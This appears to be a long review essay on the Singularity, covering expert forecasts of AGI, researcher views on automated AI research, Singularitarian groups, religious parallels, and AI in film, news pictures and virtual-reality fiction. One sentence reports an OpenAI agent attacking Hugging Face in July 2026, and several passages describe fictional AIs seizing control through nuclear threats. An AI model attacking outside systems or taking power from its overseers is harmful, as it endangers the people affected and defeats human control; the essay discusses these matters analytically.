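The largest current project is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute started in 2025. It regularly surveys computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy, and superforecasters (people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests). Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of laboratory leaders' claims about imminent superintelligence.

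The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a panel's forecasts from April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming they would, the median expert's central estimate for the date was 2050.

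That is easy to misread as an even chance of AGI by 2050. Half of 80% is 40%, so the two medians together imply a chance of about 40% by 2050 and an even chance only in the late 2050s. (This is rough, because the expert with the median answer to one question need not have the median answer to the other.)

The panel also rates AI on a scale of technological importance. On average, experts gave an 11% chance that by 2040 AI would belong on the top level, alongside the rise of humans. Vinge compared the Singularity to that same event in 1993. The experts thought AI would most likely rank with electricity, and the share who considered that level the most likely had risen from 38% to 53% over nine months.

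Wording was also a problem in the panel's first report, which gave 23% as the average expert's estimate of the chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The experts had instead predicted what percentage of the panel would choose the word "rapid" in 2030. titotal, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, showed how the two numbers can differ. An expert might think rapid progress has a 23% chance, and expect 90% of the panel to recognize it if it happens and 20% to report it even if it doesn't. That expert should answer 36%. The institute corrected its text, but defended this type of question because it can later check the answers, which it can't do with private opinions. At least one panellist admitted misreading the question, so it is unclear what the 23% measures.

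The panel has tended to underestimate AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers a late-2025 survey round that the institute designed around the self-improvement loop. The round included a question about a test of very hard programming problems, but none about the probability of an intelligence explosion. The median expert expected the best score on the test to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, although one reader noted that this meant solving 5 of 15 problems.

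Mathematics is a clearer example. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. These are seven famous problems that each carried a million-dollar prize. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of the experts put the chance at only 30%. AI helped to prove one of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. Researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey had expected a result of this kind to take about 27 years.

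These misses are a reason to expect the milestones earlier than the panel predicted, but they are weaker evidence for an intelligence explosion. Huge investment in computing power could bring AI to every milestone early, even if AI's own research contributed little to the next round of improvement.

METR (2025) asked about acceleration itself, in a pilot survey of only 8 AI forecasters and 10 superforecasters. The forecasters estimated the chance that, in some two-year period before 2029, AI would advance as much as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. METR counted better algorithms as additional computing power. The median estimate was 20% among the AI forecasters and 8% among the superforecasters. When asked to assume that AI could outdo researchers at month-long open-ended projects, the superforecasters raised their median to 18%, while the AI forecasters' median stayed at about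 20%.

The two groups nearly agreed about the acceleration but disagreed widely about its consequences. METR asked about four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling in one year. The AI forecasters' median probability was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Asking both groups to assume a tenfold acceleration did not close the gap. Some of the disagreement about the Singularity therefore seems to be about how quickly the rest of the world can change, and better measurements inside AI companies will not resolve that part.

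### Why researchers disagree

Interviews bring out people's reasons better than surveys do. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers, most of them at leading AI companies or universities, in August and September 2025. Twenty ranked automating AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but 16 interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth, most often about computing power.

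Field and colleagues told the participants that an intelligence explosion meant AI building better AI, faster each time, with "exponential growth in AI capabilities" and eventually no need for humans. This is a weaker condition than the one in the AI Impacts question, which required progress to become more than ten times faster. If machines took over all the research but only kept up an exponential trend, that might meet much of the interview definition but not the survey's.

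The participants also don't represent the field as a whole. Field and colleagues invited 182 people. They found ten of their 25 participants through personal contacts and recommendations, and another seven by searching for papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement. People who think the subject is silly would seldom turn up in such a search or agree to discuss it for an hour.

The interviews do show that companies and universities treat the subject differently. Researchers at the companies said that their leaders encouraged them to talk about it. One had watched several years of arguments against rapid progress turn out to be wrong. A university researcher said that anyone who raised it there risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and another participant mentioned fear of losing funding. Participants also noted that believers tend to leave universities for the companies,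 and that companies have investors to impress. Each side's opinion therefore has an explanation that does not depend on the evidence.

Participants who knew the Chinese research community reported widespread skepticism there about an intelligence explosion. In the AI Impacts survey, researchers with first degrees from Asia expected machines to outdo people at every task 11 years sooner than other respondents did. Perhaps researchers in China expect very capable machines but not an intelligence explosion, though the two samples are too different to tell.

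*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) suggests that experts also disagree because many of them, though highly skilled in machine learning, have had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety. The least concerned were also the least familiar with these ideas. This may be because reading the arguments persuades people, or because people who expect to find them foolish don't read them. A survey taken at one moment can't distinguish between these explanations.

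The stigma seems to have faded since those interviews. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) notes that the field now considers recursive self-improvement a real possibility, and that a startup named Recursive is devoted entirely to it. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns of "a real risk" that AI development will accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control it. The signers ask the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI research. Because they chose to sign, their number doesn't show what share of all employees at these companies agrees.

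*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the most advanced AI development. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, about 35% said slower progress would make them most optimistic. The questions were different, so the size of the change is uncertain. A researcher can also want AI to slow down because of its effect on jobs or elections without expecting an intelligence explosion.

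### What company leaders predict

Leaders of AI companies mostly give much earlier dates than the panel. These are individual opinions from people who see unpublished results and also have products to sell.

| Who | When | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Jack Clark, Anthropic | May 2026 | 60% chance by the end of 2028 of an AI system that could build its own successor without help |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | October 2026 | AGI within two to three years |
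| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | November 2026 | Provisionally, 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 |

Cunningham and colleagues quote Clark's forecast, *The Free Press Journal* reported Hassabis's in *'It's Soon'*, and Digg reported Legg's. By AGI, Hassabis means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. As a severe test, he has proposed asking whether a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 could come up with general relativity. By "minimal", Legg presumably means a lower bar than that, and perhaps lower than the panel's.

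Even so, wording can't explain the whole gap, since the median expert's forecasts imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. None of the three leaders predicted an intelligence explosion in these statements. Clark's forecast comes closest, because a system that builds its own successor has completed one cycle of self-improvement, but the successor might be only slightly better.

### The people who call themselves Singularitarians

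Most researchers in these surveys treat the Singularity as one possibility among several, but for a smaller number of people it has been a cause, or at least an identity. The first organized group was the Extropians, who formed around *Extropy*, a magazine that Max More and Tom Morrow started in California in 1988. They hoped that technology would abolish ageing and death and greatly increase human intelligence, and most of them distrusted governments. Their email list brought together several people who later shaped the debate about AI risk, including Yudkowsky and Bostrom.

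Mark Plus, an Extropian, coined the word "Singularitarian" in 1991 for someone who believes in the Singularity. In 2000 Yudkowsky narrowed it to someone who thinks creating greater-than-human intelligence is desirable and works to bring it about. Kurzweil applied it much more loosely in 2005, to anyone who understands the Singularity and has reflected on what it means for their own life. Yudkowsky now campaigns to stop companies from building superintelligence, so he no longer meets his own definition.

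The Singularity Institute began as a Singularitarian project in his sense. In 2006 it helped launch the Singularity Summit, an annual conference. It later handed the conference and the use of the word "Singularity" to Singularity University, then renamed itself. Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis had founded the university in 2008 at a NASA site in Silicon Valley. The university was unaccredited and mostly taught executives and entrepreneurs about fast-improving technologies. Someone could find a course there useful without believing that machines would ever design their successors.

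The largest group today is r/singularity, a Reddit forum with more than three million members, who discuss new AI models, unemployment, longer lives and full-dive virtual reality. Joining takes one click, so membership is a very poor measure of how many people believe in a Singularity. An anthropologist who studied a transhumanist society in Britain, whose members wanted to use technology to overcome human limits, found 681 people in its Facebook group but only about 60 at its conference.

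The people at that conference were mostly young white men studying philosophy, science or engineering. One speaker told them they had a moral duty to abolish suffering by altering human beings to be happier from birth. Somebody objected that this sounded like *Brave New World*. The speaker replied that Huxley's citizens were stagnant, whereas really happy people would be more active and go out and explore. The discussion moved on to life beyond Earth in bodies that people today might not recognize as human.

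The anthropologist contrasted this with despair about a future in which machines dominate people, and gave LessWrong, an online forum on reasoning and AI, as an example. The anthropologist saw both groups as anxious, because those who hope to abolish suffering and death start from distress about the world as it is. This is probably partly right, but if hope and despair both count as signs of anxiety, it is hard to think of a strong view about the future that would not.

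### The comparison with religion

In Ken MacLeod's 1998 novel *The Cassini Division*, the Singularity is "the Rapture for nerds". Some evangelical Christians believe that God will take the faithful bodily up to heaven in the Rapture, before the world ends. People use the joke, usually quoted as "the rapture of the nerds", to accuse Singularitarians of having the same hope and expressing it in technical language.

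For *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, interviewed roboticists and users of Second Life, an online virtual world, and compared the books of Moravec and Kurzweil with ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. In both, he found people who felt trapped in a divided and unsatisfactory world and expected to escape to a perfect one, where they would live for ever in new bodies. In the technological version, evolution or technological progress guarantees the outcome, much as God does in the religious one.

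The resemblance goes well beyond a shared mood. Moravec even speculated that future machines might bring back the dead by simulating them. But the resemblance is much closer for some versions of the Singularity than for others.

| Ancient apocalypse | Moravec or Kurzweil | Good's argument of 1965 |
|---|---|---|
| The present world is corrupt | The human body is frail and the brain is slow | No equivalent |
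| God guarantees the ending | Evolution or accelerating returns drives progress | An explosion follows if someone builds the first machine |
| A new world replaces this one | Intelligence spreads through the universe, and virtual reality is as good as real | No equivalent |
| The faithful receive perfect bodies | People upload their minds or merge with machines | No equivalent |
| The dead rise | Machines may simulate people who have died | No equivalent |

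Good's remarks about human survival and extinction are not premises of his argument. The religious pattern appears mainly in what people hope to get from the machines, such as immortality and a better world, and very little of it concerns how one machine would build another.

### Does the resemblance count against the idea?

The standard reply is that a belief's origin or appeal does not show that it is false. Georges Lemaître, who proposed in 1931 that the universe had expanded from a single "primeval atom", was a Catholic priest. The astronomer Fred Hoyle, who named the theory the "Big Bang", preferred a universe with no beginning and suspected that religion explained the theory's appeal. In 1965 radio astronomers reported the faint radiation that a hot early universe should have left behind, and most physicists accepted the theory.

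The reply works for Good's argument, because anyone can check its steps without knowing what its supporters hope for. It works less well when someone asks us to take a date on trust. If people would believe in a Singularity in 2045 whatever the evidence, their belief is not evidence for it, no matter how many of them share it.

Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, noticed that colleagues who wanted to upload their minds tended to predict that this would become possible at about the time they turned seventy. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala looked for a similar pattern in a collection of dated predictions of human-level AI, and found no tendency for the dates to fall just within the forecaster's lifetime. This is evidence against the simplest form of the claim that wishful thinking shapes the forecasts, at least for AI forecasters in general, though Kurzweil has said openly that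 he hopes to survive until people can live for ever.

Many current believers also expect the outcome to be terrible. A theory that people believe in the Singularity because it comforts them can't easily explain those who expect it to kill their children. Their thinking could still be religious, because apocalypses have always included destruction and usually promise salvation only to a few.

### Who gains from the idea

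A less flattering explanation is that grand predictions attract money. Geraci argued that such promises helped robotics and AI win prestige and research funding. In a post about the expert panel, Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes *The Economist*'s suspicion that people make some of the grandest claims with "at least one eye on marketing". A startup founder told Field and colleagues that the big laboratories have to raise another $20 billion every year, and that this depends on managing investors' expectations. A company that might soon own a self-improving machine is worth more than one that sells a good chatbot, and even a warning that the machine could be dangerous implies that it will be powerful.

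The UCL survey team made a related complaint, quoted in Tech Brew (2025), that the variety of opinion among researchers is "drowned out by the loud voices of a few powerful people", some of whom run AI companies. That is a fair description of the news. The AI Impacts surveys and the expert panel both found a wide spread of opinion that readers would not guess from the statements of Hassabis, Legg and Clark.

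Company leaders' self-interest is a good reason to discount what they say, but it doesn't show that their claims are false. A drug company profits when its drug works, so regulators ask for trials. The equivalent for AI companies is outside measurement, such as METR's work at Anthropic, though the company's redactions limit how much of it the public can check.

Self-interest also fails to explain why many people take an intelligence explosion seriously. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in 2026 and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to self-improving superintelligence. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* want the world to be able to slow down the work they are paid to do. Chan and colleagues include people at OpenAI and Anthropic, but also university researchers who would gain little from a higher share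 price. Critics at universities have incentives too, if the interview participants are right that raising the subject there harms a person's reputation.

Company statements are also mixed. In the same month as Hassabis's forecast, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, which suggests that the company isn't interested only in hype.

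## Robots and thinking machines in film, fiction and press pictures

Few people with an opinion about the Singularity have read Good or Chalmers, but most have seen a film with a thinking machine in it. Several researchers have sorted or counted the portrayals, and their results support only part of what critics often complain about, that such films are all about killer robots.

### Four hopes and four fears

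Cave and Dihal (2019), in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, surveyed 300 works of fiction and nonfiction and sorted what people imagine about intelligent machines into four hopes, each with a matching fear. Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, in *Scary Robots*, later turned these eight hopes and fears into short statements for a survey of the British public. The table paraphrases those statements.

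| Hope | What AI would do | Matching fear | How it would go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immortality | Improve medicine until people can live forever | Inhumanity | People become more machine than human |
| Ease | Take over everyday tasks | Obsolescence | Nobody needs people any more |
| Gratification | Be the perfect friend and meet every desire | Alienation | People prefer machines to one another |
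| Dominance | Provide smarter weapons | Uprising | Machines become more powerful than people |

The difference between a hope and its corresponding fear is mostly control. For example, intelligent weapons give a country dominance, unless it loses control of them and faces an uprising.

The writers who developed the idea of the Singularity fit this scheme well. Good expected machines to free people from work and worried that they might make the human race redundant. Kurzweil hopes for immortality, and Vinge's picture of an immortal mind as a repeating tape loop expresses a fear of inhumanity. But none of the eight entries involves a machine designing a better machine. They describe how AI might help or harm people, and a story can be about any of these entries without including an intelligence explosion.

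The scheme also doesn't show how common each idea is, because a fear gets a row in the table whether it appears in two works or two hundred.

### Friends and villains

Nadine Hammele analysed Western feature films about AI from the 1970s to the 2010s for a book that *Threat, liberation and relationship* (Kurpicz-Briki, 2024) summarises. Hammele used a narrow definition of AI and left out cyborgs and robots from other planets.

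An AI is a threat in 29 of the films, to the whole of society in 15 and to individuals in 14. In another 21, humans want to imprison, reprogramme or destroy an AI, and somebody has to free it. The remaining 20 are about relationships, mostly romantic, and all the romances eventually fail. If no film belongs to two groups, machines threaten society as a whole in about a fifth of the films.

A much larger but rougher count gives similar results. Stat Significant's newsletter article *How Often is AI Depicted in Movies* used a model trained to classify more than 24,000 plot summaries from Wikipedia. It found that AI appears in nearly 15% of this decade's mainstream films and is the villain about half the time. The model must have misclassified some summaries, and the article gives no error rate. Still, the villains' share has stayed about the same for seventy years, even as the real technology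 improved. But the villains' methods changed. Hammele found that they relied on physical strength up to the 1990s and more on cunning, manipulation and networks in the 2010s.

Fictional AI is also more varied than critics allow. *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása* (Pintér, 2026), a Hungarian review of the research, describes how Hirotaka Osawa and colleagues sorted 115 fictional AIs into humanlike characters, intelligent machines, helpers such as vehicles, and infrastructure. Pintér thinks this makes the usual criticism of science fiction look badly oversimplified. I'm less sure, because Osawa's team chose its examples partly for their diversity. The study shows that other kinds of AI exist in fiction, but it doesn't show that many people have encountered them.

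### Why the machine has a body

The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* reports discussions from four workshops held in 2017 and 2018, which brought together more than 150 researchers, journalists, artists and others. It is not a systematic review, but it offers two reasons why fictional AI so often looks human. People regard themselves as the most intelligent animals, so they picture other intelligent beings, including gods and angels, in human form. They also imagine machines doing human jobs. C-3PO in *Star Wars*, for example, works as a translator and diplomat and has a metal body shaped like a human's.

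The last, practical reason is that film and television need bodies to show on screen. Sci-fi Interfaces' *Gendered AI* (2019), for which a designer catalogued 327 AI characters in films and television from 1927 to 2018, explains this in detail. A great many of these characters are robots that can pass for human. A line of dialogue is enough to establish that an actor is playing one, whereas any other robot needs a costume, a puppet, heavy make-up or special effects. Audiences are also far better at reading a human face than a machine's. *2001: A Space Odyssey* makes use of this with HAL, a murderous computer whose only face is an unblinking red lens.

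Stories also need conflict, and the Royal Society's participants pointed out that a perfect world makes a dull story. A hero can run from a robot with a body, or fight it. Once such a film succeeds, studios pay for more like it. The director Lana Wachowski complained that studios approve new films on the strength of old ones because "originality cannot be economically modelled".

Characters with bodies usually have a gender. Male characters in the catalogue outnumber female ones by about two to one, but this may have little to do with AI, since a study of 1,000 film scripts found the same ratio among speaking parts in general. Among characters whose gender is indicated only by a voice or pronoun, the ratio is five to one. That is harder to dismiss, because the writers could have chosen either gender. One person classified all the characters, and he admits that his own views may have affected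 the results. The imbalance is even greater among the fictional people who build AI. Of 116 AI scientists and engineers in 142 influential films from 1920 to 2020, 92% were men, compared with 78% of people working in AI at the time of the count.

### Four films and a short story

In *The Terminator* (1984), the standard example of a robot revolt, the AI that revolts is Skynet, a military computer network that decides all humans are a threat and starts a nuclear war. Skynet never appears on screen. The robot in the title is a soldier it sends back in time to kill the mother of a future resistance leader. In the plot, the robot looks human because it has to get into places where people are hiding, and because the time machine only works on things covered in living tissue.

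The sequel, *Terminator 2* (1991), comes closer to an intelligence explosion. One character explains that Skynet went online on 4 August 1997, learned "at a geometric rate" and became self-aware on 29 August. The explanation takes a few seconds of a film more than two hours long. Engineers developed Skynet's technology from a chip in the wreckage of the first Terminator, so Skynet helps to bring about its own creation, but it does not improve each time the loop repeats.

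The machine in *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) is a supercomputer inside a mountain, not a robot, and most of the film shows frightened people reading its messages on a display. The US president gives it control of the country's nuclear missiles. It detects a Soviet counterpart and demands a connection. The two computers start with simple multiplication and within hours have gone beyond any mathematics that people know. When the two governments cut the link, the computers launch missiles until the governments restore it. Colossus then rules by threat, ordering people to do whatever it can't do itself. It has them start planning a larger machine on Crete, which almost exactly matches Good's argument, but the film ends before anyone builds it.

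*Transcendence* (2014) is about runaway self-improvement from the start. An AI researcher, played by Johnny Depp, tells an audience that a thinking machine would soon surpass the combined intelligence of everyone who has ever lived, and that some scientists call this the Singularity. Extremists shoot him with a radioactive bullet, and his wife uploads his mind to a computer before he dies. Once online, it improves itself, makes a fortune and has her build a huge underground data centre in a desert town. The film then jumps forward two years, to a time when the machine can heal the sick and control the people it has healed. The most important part of an intelligence explosion, in which better research leads to better researchers, happens mostly during the jump. The software still has a human face, appearing on screens as Depp.

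| Film | Where the AI is | How it improves | What the audience mostly watches |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Terminator* and *Terminator 2* | A military network | It learns for 25 days, in one speech | A chase |
| *Colossus* | Computers in two countries | It learns from its counterpart and plans a larger machine | People obeying or plotting |
| *Transcendence* | A data centre | It rewrites itself, largely off screen | A marriage and a siege |

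Slow change is easier to portray in written fiction. In Isaac Asimov's story *The Last Question* (1956), people have long since stopped designing computers. Each great computer takes a million years or more to gather what it needs to design a more capable successor. Asimov published this account of recursive self-improvement three years before Good's paper on perceptrons, but each generation in the story lasts so long that there is no intelligence explosion.

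### What is missing from the picture

In late 2026, the plausible version of an intelligence explosion involves a very large number of AIs. Chan and colleagues estimated that OpenAI's computers could run the equivalent of 20 million AI researchers. *Her* (2013) touches on this kind of scale when a lonely man asks the operating system he has fallen in love with how many other people she is talking to at that moment. She says 8,316, and that she is in love with 641 of them. But the audience gets to know only one of her, and the film follows one relationship. The Indian action film *Enthiran* (2010) does show copies. A robot makes many duplicates of himself, and they join together into a giant ball, a snake and a towering man to fight the police and army.

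Research work is missing too. MIT Technology Review's *Fiction That Gets AI Right* (2017) begins with the familiar films, in which AI is a menace (*The Terminator*, *2001*), nearly destroys the world (*WarGames*), rules us (*The Matrix*) or keeps us company (*Her*). None of these roles involves designing AI, which is the job that matters to Good's argument. In real laboratories that job consists largely of changing code, running an experiment and finding that the change made little difference, which would not draw a film audience.

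Films also tend to show a single moment when the machine wakes up. The rate of progress measured at Anthropic roughly doubled over a year, with no single day on which the change happened. Someone who expects an awakening, whether in a cinema or a laboratory, may easily conclude from its absence that nothing is going on.

The films may still be right about danger, and some of their plots have aged quite well. The OpenAI agent that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had no body to photograph and worked over a network, as Colossus might have done.

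### Pictures in the news

News editors have to illustrate stories about AI, and the usual complaint is that they choose white robots and glowing blue brains. In the Reuters Institute interview *What's wrong with the robots?*, an Oxford researcher objects that a lone brain, or a robot in a thinking pose, makes AI look cleverer than it is. But in *The robot or the brain?*, Lock says the evidence that such pictures are common is anecdotal, and the evidence about brains is still mostly anecdotal.

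Two counts of robots in news pictures disagree. In *The thousand faces of images in AI news*, Zhai, Guo and colleagues (2025) used a computer to group the pictures from a website that collects AI news. Robots were the most common type, and their share rose between 2015 and 2019. By contrast, three coders who reviewed 818 pictures in six German newspapers and magazines found that robots were fairly rare and becoming rarer.

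| What the German pictures showed | 2019 | November 2022 to October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 44% | 45% |
| Robots | 16% | 7% |
| Computers and their parts | 9% | 13% |

The percentages are shares of all the things the coders identified, and one picture could contain several. In the later period they found 67 robots in 668 pictures, so at most about one picture in ten contained a robot. Most of the people pictured were the subjects of the articles, such as scientists, managers and artists. ChatGPT came out at the start of that period and gave editors a real product to show. The count did not include tabloids, which may well use more robots.

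The complaint still holds in a narrower form, because 97% of those 67 robots were humanoid. The choice of picture probably also depends on the article's subject. In Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*, Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, recalls that every early article about its work on that risk came with a picture of a Terminator. The Royal Society's participants likewise called it the image of choice for British stories on AI safety. *Robots and Code*, a case study of German articles from 2024, also finds science-fiction imagery in coverage of AI's dangers. Readers would then see a metal skull in articles about superintelligence, even if articles about a new chatbot showed its maker's face. The evidence is limited to recollections and small samples, but this pattern would explain how robots can be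 rare in AI news overall and still dominate the popular image of the Singularity.

Skin colour has been studied less systematically. The Royal Society's participants observed that stock pictures of robots tend to show a white plastic man with European features, and they connected this with a long history of racist ideas about who is intelligent. They did not give a count, but the pattern is easy to see in an image search.

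### Outside the English-speaking world

In Japan the best-known intelligent machine is Doraemon, a plump blue robot cat who is a boy's friend. Mighty Atom, known in English as Astro Boy, was the friendly hero of a comic that ran from 1952 to 1968. According to the Royal Society, Japanese fiction gives AI a body as often as Western fiction does, but makes it a friend or a tool more often than a servant. The need to make AI a character therefore seems much more widespread than the need to make it a villain.

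Nathaniel Ming Curran and colleagues, whose study Pintér reports, compared how Chinese and American newspapers covered the 2016 match in which AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, beat the champion Lee Sedol. The Chinese press was less inclined to treat the program as a threat, which the researchers attribute partly to China's lack of a tradition of stories about AI ending the world. That may be right, but national pride and government control of the press could have had the same effect, and we can't separate these explanations using coverage of one match.

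The machine revolt also has roots outside English-language fiction. The word "robot" comes from Karel Čapek's 1920 Czech play *R.U.R.*, in which artificial workers wipe out nearly all of humanity. They then discover that they can't make more robots, because somebody has burned the only instructions, and they beg the last surviving man to work out the secret again. The Polish writer Stanisław Lem imagined nearly the reverse in *Golem XIV* (1981), where a military supercomputer outgrows its makers, loses interest in war and lectures on the limits of the human mind.

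### The robots themselves

By late 2026 AI was solving well-known open problems in mathematics and writing most of the code at the leading AI companies, while robots had achieved nothing comparable. Moravec had described this pattern in *Mind Children* almost forty years earlier. Computers could already do well at intelligence tests and draughts, he wrote, but giving them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old was difficult or impossible. He explained that seeing and moving had evolved over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract thought had had very little time to evolve, so what feels hard to us is often easier to build.

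Humanoid robots can run, dance and turn somersaults, partly because engineers can rehearse these movements millions of times in simulation. Handling ordinary objects is harder. In October 2025, the company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 household humanoid, and planned to have human operators guide it remotely through chores it hadn't learned. Robots will have improved since then, but the shortage of training data is hard to fix quickly. A language model may learn from ten trillion words, which would take a person reading day and night about 76,000 years. Nobody has a comparable record of people using their hands, and ordinary video doesn't show how hard a hand is pressing.

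Good's loop could begin while robots are still clumsy, because AI research happens almost entirely on computers. So a robot struggling with a dishwasher doesn't show that the Singularity is far off, although people who picture an army of androids will think it does. Once the loop had begun, AI systems might work on the robots' software and design better hands, but factories would still have to make the hands and somebody would have to test them on real dishes. In *The Terminator*, too, Skynet takes over first and develops its humanoid soldiers afterwards.

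## How virtual reality became part of the picture

Virtual worlds entered the popular image through the writers who developed the idea of the Singularity, starting with Vinge, whereas robots entered it largely because filmmakers need characters with physical bodies. Vinge published the novella *True Names* in 1981, two years before his first column on the Singularity. Its hackers wear electrodes that connect their brains to a worldwide computer network, which they experience as a magical landscape called the Other Plane. Their enemy turns out to be a program that government researchers started and then forgot. To fight it, two hackers take over so many of the world's computers that their own minds become superhuman for a while. By the end, one of them, an old woman, is copying her personality into the network so that it will outlive her body.

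Vinge's short story "True Names" already combined a runaway AI, people enhanced by machines, virtual reality and mind uploading. Its virtual reality was fairly modest. Dynamic Subspace's *Vernor Vinge's "True Names"* (2010) compares the Other Plane to an online game world, but Vinge's electrodes carry less data than an ordinary video picture. They supply only hints, and the hackers imagine the rest, including the cold air and their wet boots.

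### From a harness to an upload

Moravec (1992), in *Pigs in Cyberspace*, described a route from virtual reality to uploading.

1. You wear a harness that controls everything you sense and measures everything you do. Connect it to a distant humanoid robot, and you seem to be inside the robot. Connect it to a computer simulation, and you seem to be inside the simulation.
2. As your body ages, you have your nerves wired straight to the electronics. You no longer need the harness, or most of your body.
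3. When your brain begins to fail, you replace it bit by bit with electronic parts that work at least as well. In the end your mind is a program that can move from one computer to another.

Moravec thought such a mind would still need a simulated body, because people begin to hallucinate after about twelve hours without sensations. He estimated that storing a brain would take 10^15 bits and that storing a body and its surroundings would take a thousand times more.

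He did not expect this to last. AI systems would not need simulated surroundings, and he compared an uploaded person among them to someone in a deep-diving suit among acrobatic dolphins. To earn a living, uploads would give up their simulated bodies, then replace more and more of their own thinking with programs bought from the AIs, until they were no longer human. The popular image of uploading as endless life in a virtual paradise omits this prediction.

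Kurzweil presented virtual reality as one of the rewards of the Singularity. The Irish Times' *Nanobots will live in our brains in the 2030s, says Google boss* quotes his prediction that nanobots will provide "full immersion virtual reality from within the nervous system" in the 2030s. In The Kurzweil Library's *Nanotech-based visualization*, he explains that billions of them would sit beside the nerve fibres from the senses. They would do nothing until you wanted to enter a virtual place, and then they would suppress the real signals and substitute the ones your senses would send if you were there. *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002) adds that people would broadcast their sensations over the internet so that others could find out what it was like to be them.

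Kurzweil told WNYC Studios that the same nanobots would also keep people healthy, make them smarter and put their brains online. This is how virtual reality came to be part of his Singularity: he expected one piece of hardware to deliver both superhuman intelligence and entertainment. (His predictions about virtual presence and touch for 2019 were among his least successful.)

### A paradise, a prison and a game

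Roger Williams's novel *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* is closer to the intelligence-explosion argument. Williams recalls that when he wrote it in 1994, only "a few wacky futurists" imagined people spending their whole lives in cyberspace. In the novel, an AI that must not let any human come to harm gains the power to rearrange matter and puts everyone into a simulated world where nobody can die. Caroline, whom the AI saved from dying of cancer, can have anything she wants and hates it. Eventually she and the AI's inventor end up naked on an empty Earth, apparently back in reality. But Williams suggests that they may still be inside the simulation, because the AI has worked out that they need hardship.

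*The Matrix* (1999) brought the same idea to a far larger audience and presented it as a prison. Machines have won a war against humanity and keep people in pods, with cables in their heads that feed them a simulation of the 1990s. The film covers the intelligence explosion in half a sentence, when a character mentions "a singular consciousness that spawned an entire race of machines". An agent of the machines explains that their first simulation was a perfect world, but people's minds rejected it.

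The term "full-dive" comes from *Sword Art Online*, a Japanese series of novels by Reki Kawahara that became a popular animated series in 2012. Full-dive virtual reality feeds a virtual world directly to the brain and shuts off the body's own senses. In the story, a human game designer uses it to trap 10,000 players, who will die in real life if they die in the game. The helmets go on sale in 2022, and no superintelligence invented them. On Reddit's r/singularity, however, people hope a superintelligence will soon give them full-dive virtual reality, among other things.

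### Three separate claims

These works give three different reasons to expect virtual worlds after the Singularity.

| Virtual reality as … | Where it appears | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Something a superintelligence builds for us | *Prime Intellect*, *The Matrix*, online talk of full-dive | It is physically possible, machines can make and test it, and whoever controls them wants to |
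| A by-product of joining brains to computers | *True Names*, Kurzweil | Implants can send detailed signals into the brain, and people accept them |
| The place where uploaded minds live | Moravec, the end of *True Names* | A copy of a brain works, is conscious and counts as the same person |

Human engineers and doctors might manage all three without an intelligence explosion, given enough time. An intelligence explosion also wouldn't guarantee any of them, because Good's argument concerns only what machines would be able to design.

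To build virtual reality for us, a superintelligence would need a motive and laws of physics that allow it. The machines in *The Matrix* use people as a source of power, which makes no sense, since people take in more energy as food than they give off as heat. Prime Intellect, Williams's fictional machine, has a more plausible motive, because its inventor built a duty to protect people into it. Williams thinks a real Singularity would very likely level off far below Prime Intellect's powers, since no amount of intelligence can exploit a law of physics that doesn't exist.

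The by-product claim assumes that hardware for improving thought would also serve the senses, which is less obvious than Kurzweil made it sound. An implant that helped someone remember or reason might connect to different parts of the brain from one that produced images, and a company could build either without the other. AI systems could also improve themselves in a data centre without connecting to anybody's brain. Vinge had thought that links between brains and computers might bring about the Singularity rather than result from it.

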